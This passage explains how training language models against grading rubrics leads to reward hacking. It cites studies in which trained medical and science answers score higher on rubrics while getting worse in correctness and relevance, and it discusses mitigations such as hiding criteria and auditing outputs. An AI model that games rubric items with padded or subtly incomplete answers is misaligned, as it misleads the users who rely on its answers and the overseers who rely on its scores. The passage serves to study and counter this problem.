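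With a weak grader, scores rose much faster than quality. Among the medical criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: giving credit when the answer met only part of a criterion, treating something unstated as stated, and accepting a related point in place of the right one.

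People may make some of these mistakes too. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a medical test graded by two groups of physicians, the physicians often agreed least about plausible replies that left important details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. A model trained on the more generous physicians' decisions could learn to leave such details out.

The rubrics themselves were a second problem, which better grading did not solve. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three stronger models to compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the better grader. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for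 conciseness.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% depended on checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. A long answer that mentions everything can therefore score well despite its errors. Even the HealthBench rubrics, which physicians wrote, put 76.1% of their weight on content that should be present.

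This evidence is limited because software generated most of the training rubrics and no people judged the answers. The AI judges without a rubric could have been wrong, although they preferred the shorter answers despite AI judges' tendency to favour long ones. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model in each main setting and did not test whether changing the balance of the rubrics would fix the problem.

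Other experiments support the general result. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some aspects of quality declined as the total rubric score rose, especially when the rubric covered other aspects more heavily. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with Mahmoud's, tracked answers to scientific questions with a stronger judge than the one used in training. The stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% and then fell to about 46%, while the training judge's score kept rising.

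### A list that training can learn

Training rewards a model for satisfying the rubric's items and ignores whatever they omit, so the model can learn the items from its scores and exploit the rubric without reading it. Diseases do not adapt to a doctor's checklist in this way.

Suppose a checklist covers 80% of a model's faults and affects evaluators as Kämmer and colleagues' lists affected students. Evaluators with the list catch 75% of the listed faults and 43% of the others. At first that amounts to 69% of all faults, compared with 49% without the list. If the developer repeatedly trains the model on the outputs they approve, the listed faults disappear faster than the others, and after four rounds only 13% of the remaining faults are on the list. Evaluators who use it then catch 47% of faults, slightly below the 49% they would catch without it. The checklist is out of date by then, but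 it was worth using because the model has fewer faults than if evaluators had never used it.

Changing the rubric items during training can slow this decline. Yang and colleagues hid a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single item earned a reward every time. Late in training, the stronger judge's average score on the scientific questions was 57.4% with half the criteria hidden and 50.4% with none hidden. But the method did not prevent the decline, and stopping training at the peak would have worked better. Hiding items also cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in the rubric before training starts, which could add missing criteria but cannot cover every fault that training will favour.

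Developers could update the list with the faults they find in random audits of approved outputs. They could also ask some evaluators for an overall verdict before showing them any criteria. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the judges without a rubric favoured the original model, so a growing gap between the overall verdicts and the rubric scores would be a reason to stop training and read the answers.
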